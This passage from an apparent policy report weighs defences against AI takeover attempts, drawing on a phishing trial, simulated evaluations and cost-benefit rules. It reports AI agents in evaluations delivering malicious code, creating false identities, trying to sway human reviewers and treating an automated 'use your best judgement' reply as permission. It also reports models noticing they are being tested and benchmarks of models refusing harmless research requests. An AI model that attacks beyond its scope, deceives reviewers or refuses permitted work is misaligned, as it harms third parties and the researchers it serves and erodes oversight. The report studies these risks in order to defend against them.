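The queue should include legitimate requests as well. Otherwise a team that refused everything would get a perfect score while suppliers went unpaid.

Reporting a suspicious request matters as much as refusing it. Suppose each person the agent approaches has a 10 per cent chance of approving its request and a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, and otherwise ignores it. If the agent can keep approaching people until someone reports it, the chance that an approval comes first is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20), or one in three. Halving the share who approve would reduce this to one in five, and so would doubling the share who report.

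Under TIBER-EU, testers log everything they do, and after the exercise they remove their software and delete or change any passwords they obtained. The institution then writes a plan that gives the cause of each weakness and names somebody to fix it. The Bank of England adds that institutions should check whether each fix works in practice.

The records of an AI exercise are another hazard, because they show which arguments worked on which people. The hospital should delete the agent's memory of the exercise and keep the records where no AI can read or train on them.

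### What a large phishing trial found

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or click on harmful links. The trial at UC San Diego Health measured how well training protects staff against it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses results from 19,789 employees, who each received one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The organisation had randomly divided them into five groups. Employees who clicked on the link saw one of four kinds of training page if they were in the four training groups, and only an error message if they were in the control group.

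Training made very little difference, with the average click rate only 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups. Staff who had recently completed their compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. In the first month 9.7 per cent of staff clicked, and by the eighth month 56 per cent had clicked at least once, so an attacker who can keep trying will probably get someone to click.

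One reason is that few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw the training page, more than half of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, and fewer than 24 per cent of those who saw the training formally completed it. People who completed an interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with, so the training may not be the cause.

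The choice of message mattered much more than training. A fake notice about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, while 30.8 per cent clicked on a false update to the holiday policy. This is a problem for any fixed threshold, such as the earlier suggestion that an agent should lose contact with approvers if more than 5 per cent of staff approve a forbidden payment. Managers could get whichever result they wanted by choosing an easy or a hard scenario. They should therefore fix a set of scenarios in advance and assign them to staff at random, as the trial did.

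The trial can't show how staff would respond to an AI. It used ten standard messages, whereas an AI could write a different one for each employee and answer their questions. Seah and colleagues note that criminals already use AI to write phishing emails. Clicking on a link is also a smaller step than approving a payment. The trial recorded clicks but not whether anyone reported the emails, so it can't show whether reporting is easier to improve than refusal.

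HR Dive reported that the researchers recommended relying more on technical measures, including two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and password managers that work only on the correct website. These measures can prevent a break-in even after a staff member clicks a link. A staff test alone would record the same click rate with or without them, but a combined exercise would show whether they stopped the attack.

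### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI has tested how often an AI agent would attempt a mixed attack. After the July incident, its researchers used an AI model to write 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a difficult cybersecurity challenge and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Each run begins with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the challenge. Another model, Opus 5, simulates the outside world, so nothing the agent does reaches a real person.

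Järviniemi and colleagues compared eight models with their developers' cyber filters switched off. They tracked whether agents reached five stages: investigating an outsider's software project, developing an attack, creating a false identity, trying to influence a human reviewer, and finally trying to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
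|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the last column makes GPT-5.5's result less reassuring. A model that holds back because the attack looks too difficult might go ahead if it were more capable or the target were easier. Opus 5.5 was also the only model that never developed and tested an attack.

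AISI had published a more detailed study of GPT-6 Astra in September, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The team ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios. The true figures might be higher, because some runs ended while the agent was still trying to open an account.

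The original instructions listed the networks that the agent was allowed to attack, and the researchers added one sentence stating that anything not on the list was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks, the most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The sentence is easy to add, so any organisation that gives agents a list of permitted targets should include it. But four failures in 49 runs are far too many for the instruction to be the only barrier.

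Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs in those ten scenarios, which could have been a useful safeguard. No person was there to answer, so the software sent its standard reply, telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic.

Tests of AI agents often use the standard reply, and an office could easily have something similar, such as an automatic acknowledgement of every request. The hospital should set its systems to deny requests whenever nobody is available, and its exercise should include a request that nobody answers.

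The opening summaries don't fully explain Astra's behaviour. In another set of scenarios without these summaries, it still took unsanctioned actions, including opening fake accounts to get free computing power and asking simulated people for help. The researchers chose those scenarios because GPT-5.6 Sol often misbehaved in them, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results could be right, because AISI looked at one kind of misconduct, in situations designed to provoke it, while OpenAI's result covers a wider range of tests. A hospital should give more weight to whichever tests are more like the work its own agent will do.

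AISI's scenarios contain both hacking and persuasion, but the people in them are simulated, so the scenarios show how often an agent would try to deceive a reviewer, not how often a real reviewer would give in. The trial in San Diego involved real people but no AI agent. A hospital can't simply multiply the rate of attempted deception in the scenarios by the click rate in the trial, because people who clicked on a standard email might respond quite differently to an agent they work with every day.

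### How much a good result proves

If an agent did nothing harmful in 100 independent trials, the hospital could rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, with the same confidence as in the earlier audit of 300 payments. A 3 per cent rate would still mean about 30 harmful actions in every 1,000 similar situations.

Repeated runs of the same scenario add less information than independent trials. If there were no failures in 500 independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to about 0.6 per cent. But if the 500 trials are five runs of each of 100 scenarios, and an agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the limit is still about 3 per cent. The real limit is probably somewhere in between, and it applies only to situations like those in the test. In September, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed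 failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Tests of staff have the same problem on a smaller scale. If 3 of 60 clerks approve a forbidden payment, the observed rate is 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent. The hospital would need several rounds before it could tell whether a change had helped.

Awareness of being tested can also distort the results, and may explain some of the newer Anthropic models' restraint. Mythos 5, which attacked most often, mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. An agent that thinks its victims are simulated may instead attack more freely than it would in real life. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89 per cent of runs GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the other models.

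The simulation might therefore partly explain Astra's high attack rate. Souly and colleagues still find the rate worrying, because the attacks broke the rules of the task whether or not the victims were real. Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. It once dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it counted only 63 characters.

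Using real clerks and real office procedures would make an exercise more convincing to the agent. But clerks who have just agreed to take part in a test are likely to read requests more carefully than usual, which would make the hospital look safer than it is. Spreading the exercise over several months would help, as would comparing the first weeks with the later ones.

The distortion matters less if the exercises never stop. Staff who always know that the next request might be a test would meet a real attack in the same frame of mind. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study in which emails warning of consequences for failing future tests worked as well as training. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the reminder. A hospital that wants staff to admit their mistakes should send reminders that don't threaten consequences.

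The ECB calls its tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments", and an AI agent can change much faster than a bank. The supplier may replace the model overnight, while the clerks and payment rules stay the same. So the hospital could rerun the sealed part of the exercise whenever the model changes, and repeat the part with real clerks less often.

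## Counting the costs of each measure

Every defence has drawbacks, even if no AI ever attempts a takeover. For example, rerunning an exercise every time a supplier updates its model takes staff time. Defences cost money, and they can also delay work, make an AI less useful, raise false alarms, intrude on people's privacy, give managers false confidence, or give too much power to whoever controls them. There are very few measured figures for the last three drawbacks. There are figures for the others, mostly from software development and biology.

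### Computing power and waiting time

Filters on what a model reads and writes have become much cheaper. Anthropic found that using a small model to screen a larger one added about 25 per cent to running costs. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its first full filtering system added 23.7 per cent, while the newer one adds about 1 per cent. Like OpenAI's monitoring, the newer system runs its powerful classifier only on what a cheap first check flags.

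Monitoring agents seems to cost more. OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent, probably because its automated investigators examine long sequences of actions.

The main drawback of human approvals is the time they take. Coding agents have usually had to ask before running a command that might do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests, and that the company has made an automated check the default instead. With the check, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Business users who chose to adopt it also submitted about 25 per cent more code changes for review, though they may have differed from other users to begin with.

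The time spent on approvals added little safety. A research firm working for Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The gap may be smaller in real work, because Anthropic sells the automated check and the testers had no project of their own to protect. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, which suggests that people pay attention to larger, less frequent decisions. The hospital should therefore ask its clerks to approve payments to new accounts rather than every file the invoice agent opens.

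### False alarms and refusals

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing an automated check on 10,000 actions by agents inside the company. A fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage reduced this to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

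A false alarm in this system usually leads to only one retry, because the agent is told that the check blocked its action and tries another way. An alarm that a person has to investigate takes far more work, so a hospital with few security staff has more reason than Anthropic to accept some extra misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

An average refusal rate can mislead, because a filter that most users never notice can make a model almost useless to a few, such as biologists. Anthropic's newer filter refused only 0.05 per cent of harmless queries during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found that 19 models refused an average of 20 per cent of protein-design requests involving harmless human proteins, and three of the models refused more than half.

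Refusing more requests doesn't always add protection. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 33 per cent of the harmless requests and Opus 4.7 refused 77 per cent, yet both refused every request in the most dangerous category. Grok 4.20 refused 3 per cent of the harmless requests and 82 per cent of the most dangerous ones, so a model can distinguish the categories fairly well without turning away most honest researchers. The benchmark can't establish how many of the most dangerous requests a model should refuse, because even those had a plausible research purpose.

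A high refusal rate can also lead a manager to think a safeguard is working when it is mostly stopping honest people. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 that concealed a biological hazard, all written by experts. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent for the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent for the concealed hazards, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. The refusals seemed to depend more on words such as "pathogen" than on the biology.

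Refusals meant to prevent hacking can even weaken other defences by hindering the people who protect computer systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. The models refused 12.2 per cent of requests overall, and 43.8 per cent of requests for help making a system harder to attack. They refused more often when students said they had permission. All three models date from 2024, so the rates are probably out of date.

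### Costs without figures

Nobody seems to have measured how much privacy AI monitoring takes away, or how much power it gives to the people who run it. There are no good figures for rotating overseers or waiting periods either. The estimate that the finance ministry loses 17 hours a day to memory limits is based on assumptions about how long officials spend repeating themselves.

A planner can still record a measure's effects on privacy and power without putting a price on them. For privacy, the hospital could count how many employees' messages its monitors read and how many people can open the logs. For power, it could list who can change a filter, who can see every alert and who can exempt someone from a rule. If one person is on all three lists, the hospital has a problem regardless of the measure's price.

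### The break-even rule

A simple rule helps to compare these costs with the benefits. A measure is worth its cost C if

p × L × r + B > C

Here p is the chance of a takeover attempt in a year, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the measure averts, B is the yearly value of the measure's side benefits, and C is its full yearly cost, including delays and lost work. *Risk-informed decision support for assessing the costs and benefits* (Stewart, 2010) applies a more detailed version to protecting buildings and bridges from terrorists, counting reduced ordinary crime as a side benefit and traffic delays as a cost.

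Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and would avert 1 per cent of a $1 trillion loss, or $10 billion. With no side benefits, it breaks even if the chance of an attempt is 0.1 per cent a year. If it also prevents $6 million of ordinary fraud each year, the break-even chance falls to 0.04 per cent. If the side benefits cover the whole cost, the break-even chance is zero and the measure is strictly no-regret.

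Stewart recommends that a planner who doesn't know p calculate the break-even chance first and then ask whether the real chance is likely to be higher. Stewart and Mueller (2013) did this for defences against hijackers in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*. Light barriers that protect the cockpit while its door is open would cost $13.5 million a year for all US airliners. They would break even if, without them, one hijacking would succeed every 200 years. Air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year and would break even only if, without them, more than two hijackings would succeed each year, so a planner could tell that the barriers should be bought first without knowing the true risk.

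How likely a takeover attempt must be for a measure to break even can depend on whether the attempt would use force or persuasion. Suppose a $10 million measure averts 2 per cent of the loss from a hard-power takeover and none of the loss from a persuasion-led one. It breaks even at a 0.05 per cent chance of an attempt if every attempt would use force, 0.1 per cent if half would use persuasion, and 0.5 per cent if nine in ten would. A measure that costs the same but averts 1 per cent of the loss from either kind of takeover breaks even at 0.1 per cent in all three cases.

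When valuing a measure, the planner should count only the losses it would avert that the organisation's other defences would not. Stewart gives the example of a bridge whose strengthened columns and girders together have a 94 per cent chance of preventing a collapse. Adding guards who would foil half of all attacks raises this to 97 per cent, so the guards contribute only 3 percentage points.

The rule is easy to abuse, because a large enough loss can justify almost any measure. If L is $1,000 trillion, the same $10 million measure breaks even at a chance of one in a million. The rule is therefore more reliable for ranking measures against the same loss than for deciding whether to buy a particular one.

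### The measures compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the evidence for each measure.

| Measure | Effect on persuasion | Effect on force | Cost if no attack comes | Side benefits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending caps and outbound network limits | Weak | Strong | Set-up, a few blocked jobs | Stops runaway bills and data theft | Close to strictly no-regret |
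| Narrow permissions | Weak, since the AI can still ask people | Strong | Set-up, unusual cases done by hand | Less fraud, fewer costly errors | Strictly no-regret at most organisations |
| Logs and decoys | Weak, except over months | Good | Storage, some privacy | Catches thieves, explains faults | Strictly no-regret if few people can read the logs |
| AI monitors and filters | Weak | Good | About 1–20% more computing, false alarms, refusals | Blocks agents' mistakes | Low-regret if refusals are rare |
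| Removing skills from a model | None shown without making it less useful | Fair, if the AI can't retrain itself | Extra training, lost usefulness | Few | Low-regret for some dangerous biology |
| Memory limits | Fair | Fair | Very little for routine tasks, high for long projects | Less flattery, more privacy | Strictly no-regret for routine tasks only |
| Rotating overseers | Uncertain, and can backfire | Little | Training time | Cover for absences, fresh eyes | Low-regret with a small pool |
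| Intensive staff vetting | Weak | Fair against human insiders | Privacy, false accusations, silence | Finds some thieves and spies | Not no-regret |
| Waiting periods and separate approvals | Good | Indirect, by keeping other safeguards on | Delay, bad rules that last longer | Prevents hasty decisions | Low-regret if the wait fits the risk |
| Combined exercises | Reveals gaps | Reveals gaps | Staff time, some stress | Practice against fraud and theft | Low-regret |

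Narrow permissions have the clearest everyday benefits, because agents can cause trouble without having a hidden goal. Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes includes deleting shared code, uploading an engineer's login token and trying to alter a live database. In another case, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to grant full control of the account before an automated check stopped it.

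Suppose narrow permissions cost the hospital £15,000 a year in staff time and prevent one wrong payment of £40,000 every two years. Avoiding those payments saves an average of £20,000 a year, so the hospital gains £5,000 a year even if no AI ever attacks it. Keeping logs costs less, and without them the hospital might never learn how a wrong payment happened. Completely isolating an agent is harder to justify on these grounds, because staff have to reconfigure the isolation whenever the agent needs a new tool.

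Memory limits pass the same test for the invoice agent, which hardly needs a memory, but they probably fail it for the finance ministry. At £30 an hour, the 17 hours the ministry would lose each day would cost about £110,000 over 220 working days. Less flattering advice is a benefit, but few ministries would pay that much for it. If the limits would avert 1 per cent of a £10 billion loss, they would break even when the yearly chance of an attempt was 0.11 per cent. An approved background file that saved four-fifths of the time would cut the cost to about £22,000 and the break-even chance to 0.022 per cent.

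Capability removal does worse, because a developer gains little from it if no attack comes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confined biology to one part of a small model and then deleted that part, which slowed the model's learning of other subjects by 6 per cent. On a $100 million training run, that would cost about $6 million. Filtering training data can be wasteful too. They note that the *Deep Ignorance* filter removed more than 8 per cent of the data, and only 44 per cent of what its classifier flagged was hazardous.

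But filtering needn't harm other work. Some of Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models even did slightly better at one task on non-viral proteins. The protection was uneven, though, and easy to undo. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 78 per cent of the lost ability to model viral sequences, while predictions about mutations in the influenza family hardly got worse. Filtering is therefore a reasonable precaution when it has almost no effect on other users, but it isn't strictly no-regret. A virologist also loses as much when a model lacks a skill as when it refuses to help.

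### Money that could go to alignment

Money spent on these defences can't also go to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This is a serious objection for anyone worried about both persuasion and hard power, because an AI without the goal of taking over wouldn't use either to do so. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) makes a similar complaint about counter-terrorism, arguing that governments neglect opportunity costs and overreact.

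The objection doesn't apply to measures that pay for themselves, since they leave more money for research. For the others, the reply is that society probably spends too little on AI risk in total. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person. In most versions of his model, this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if the calculation gives no weight to future generations. The result depends on how effectively the spending reduces the risk, and a larger budget can't immediately produce more skilled researchers.

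The objection is therefore strongest against defences that need the same people as alignment research. Designing a new method of capability removal might take researchers away from alignment, while setting a hospital's permissions does not. Relying on alignment alone would still be unwise while nobody can reliably tell a well-aligned model from one that behaves well only because it knows it is being tested.

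### Falling behind careless competitors

A careful developer pays the whole cost of its safeguards but receives only part of the benefit. If the company in the $10 million example would lose at most $50 billion of the $1 trillion, its own break-even chance rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent. Mengesha argues that this gap leads companies to invest too little and rely on others' efforts. If careful companies lose customers as a result, careless ones may also build the most powerful systems.

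This objection has little force against safeguards that add little expense or delay. A filter that adds 1 per cent to computing costs is unlikely to decide a race between companies, and the automated check let Anthropic's agents work faster than human approvals did. The objection is much stronger against long pauses or frequent refusals. In *RefusalBench*, refusals of harmless requests ranged from none to 92 per cent depending on the model, so a frustrated biologist can easily change supplier, and so can someone with bad intentions. One company may therefore lose business by being strict without making anyone safer.

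Expensive measures therefore need rules that apply to competitors too. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies and could lose a deposit if they failed to act. This might help because each company would know more about how the others would respond. But a registry can't bind a developer in a country that refuses to join, and companies have reasons to keep their plans vague.

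### Power for whoever controls the safeguards

Secrecy and surveillance can protect an AI system from thieves while making it easier for its owners to misuse. Forethought warns that chief executives or government officials could demand exclusive access to the most capable systems on security grounds, then use those systems to seize power. Monitoring every employee's messages could help these leaders find anyone likely to object.

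The break-even rule can include the danger of a human power grab as a cost. Suppose a power grab would also cause a $1 trillion loss, and a security measure raises its chance by 1 in 100,000 a year. That adds $10 million to the measure's yearly cost, so a $10 million measure that broke even at a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI takeover attempt would now need a 0.2 per cent chance. Nobody can estimate such a small change in probability, but it could be enough to cancel out a measure's benefit.

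Forethought recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several independent groups, and disclose what those systems can do and how the company uses its computing power. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. These steps create security risks, because each additional group could give thieves another way in and an AI more people to persuade. Outsiders could avoid some of that risk by using a model on the developer's machines instead of receiving its weights.

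The danger is greater with vetting and message monitoring, which give managers many new powers over people. A spending cap or a narrow permission gives them few, because it restricts the AI and reveals little about staff. An organisation that needs vetting or monitoring could let its security team see alerts about AI agents, but require approval from someone outside management before anyone searches a named employee's records.
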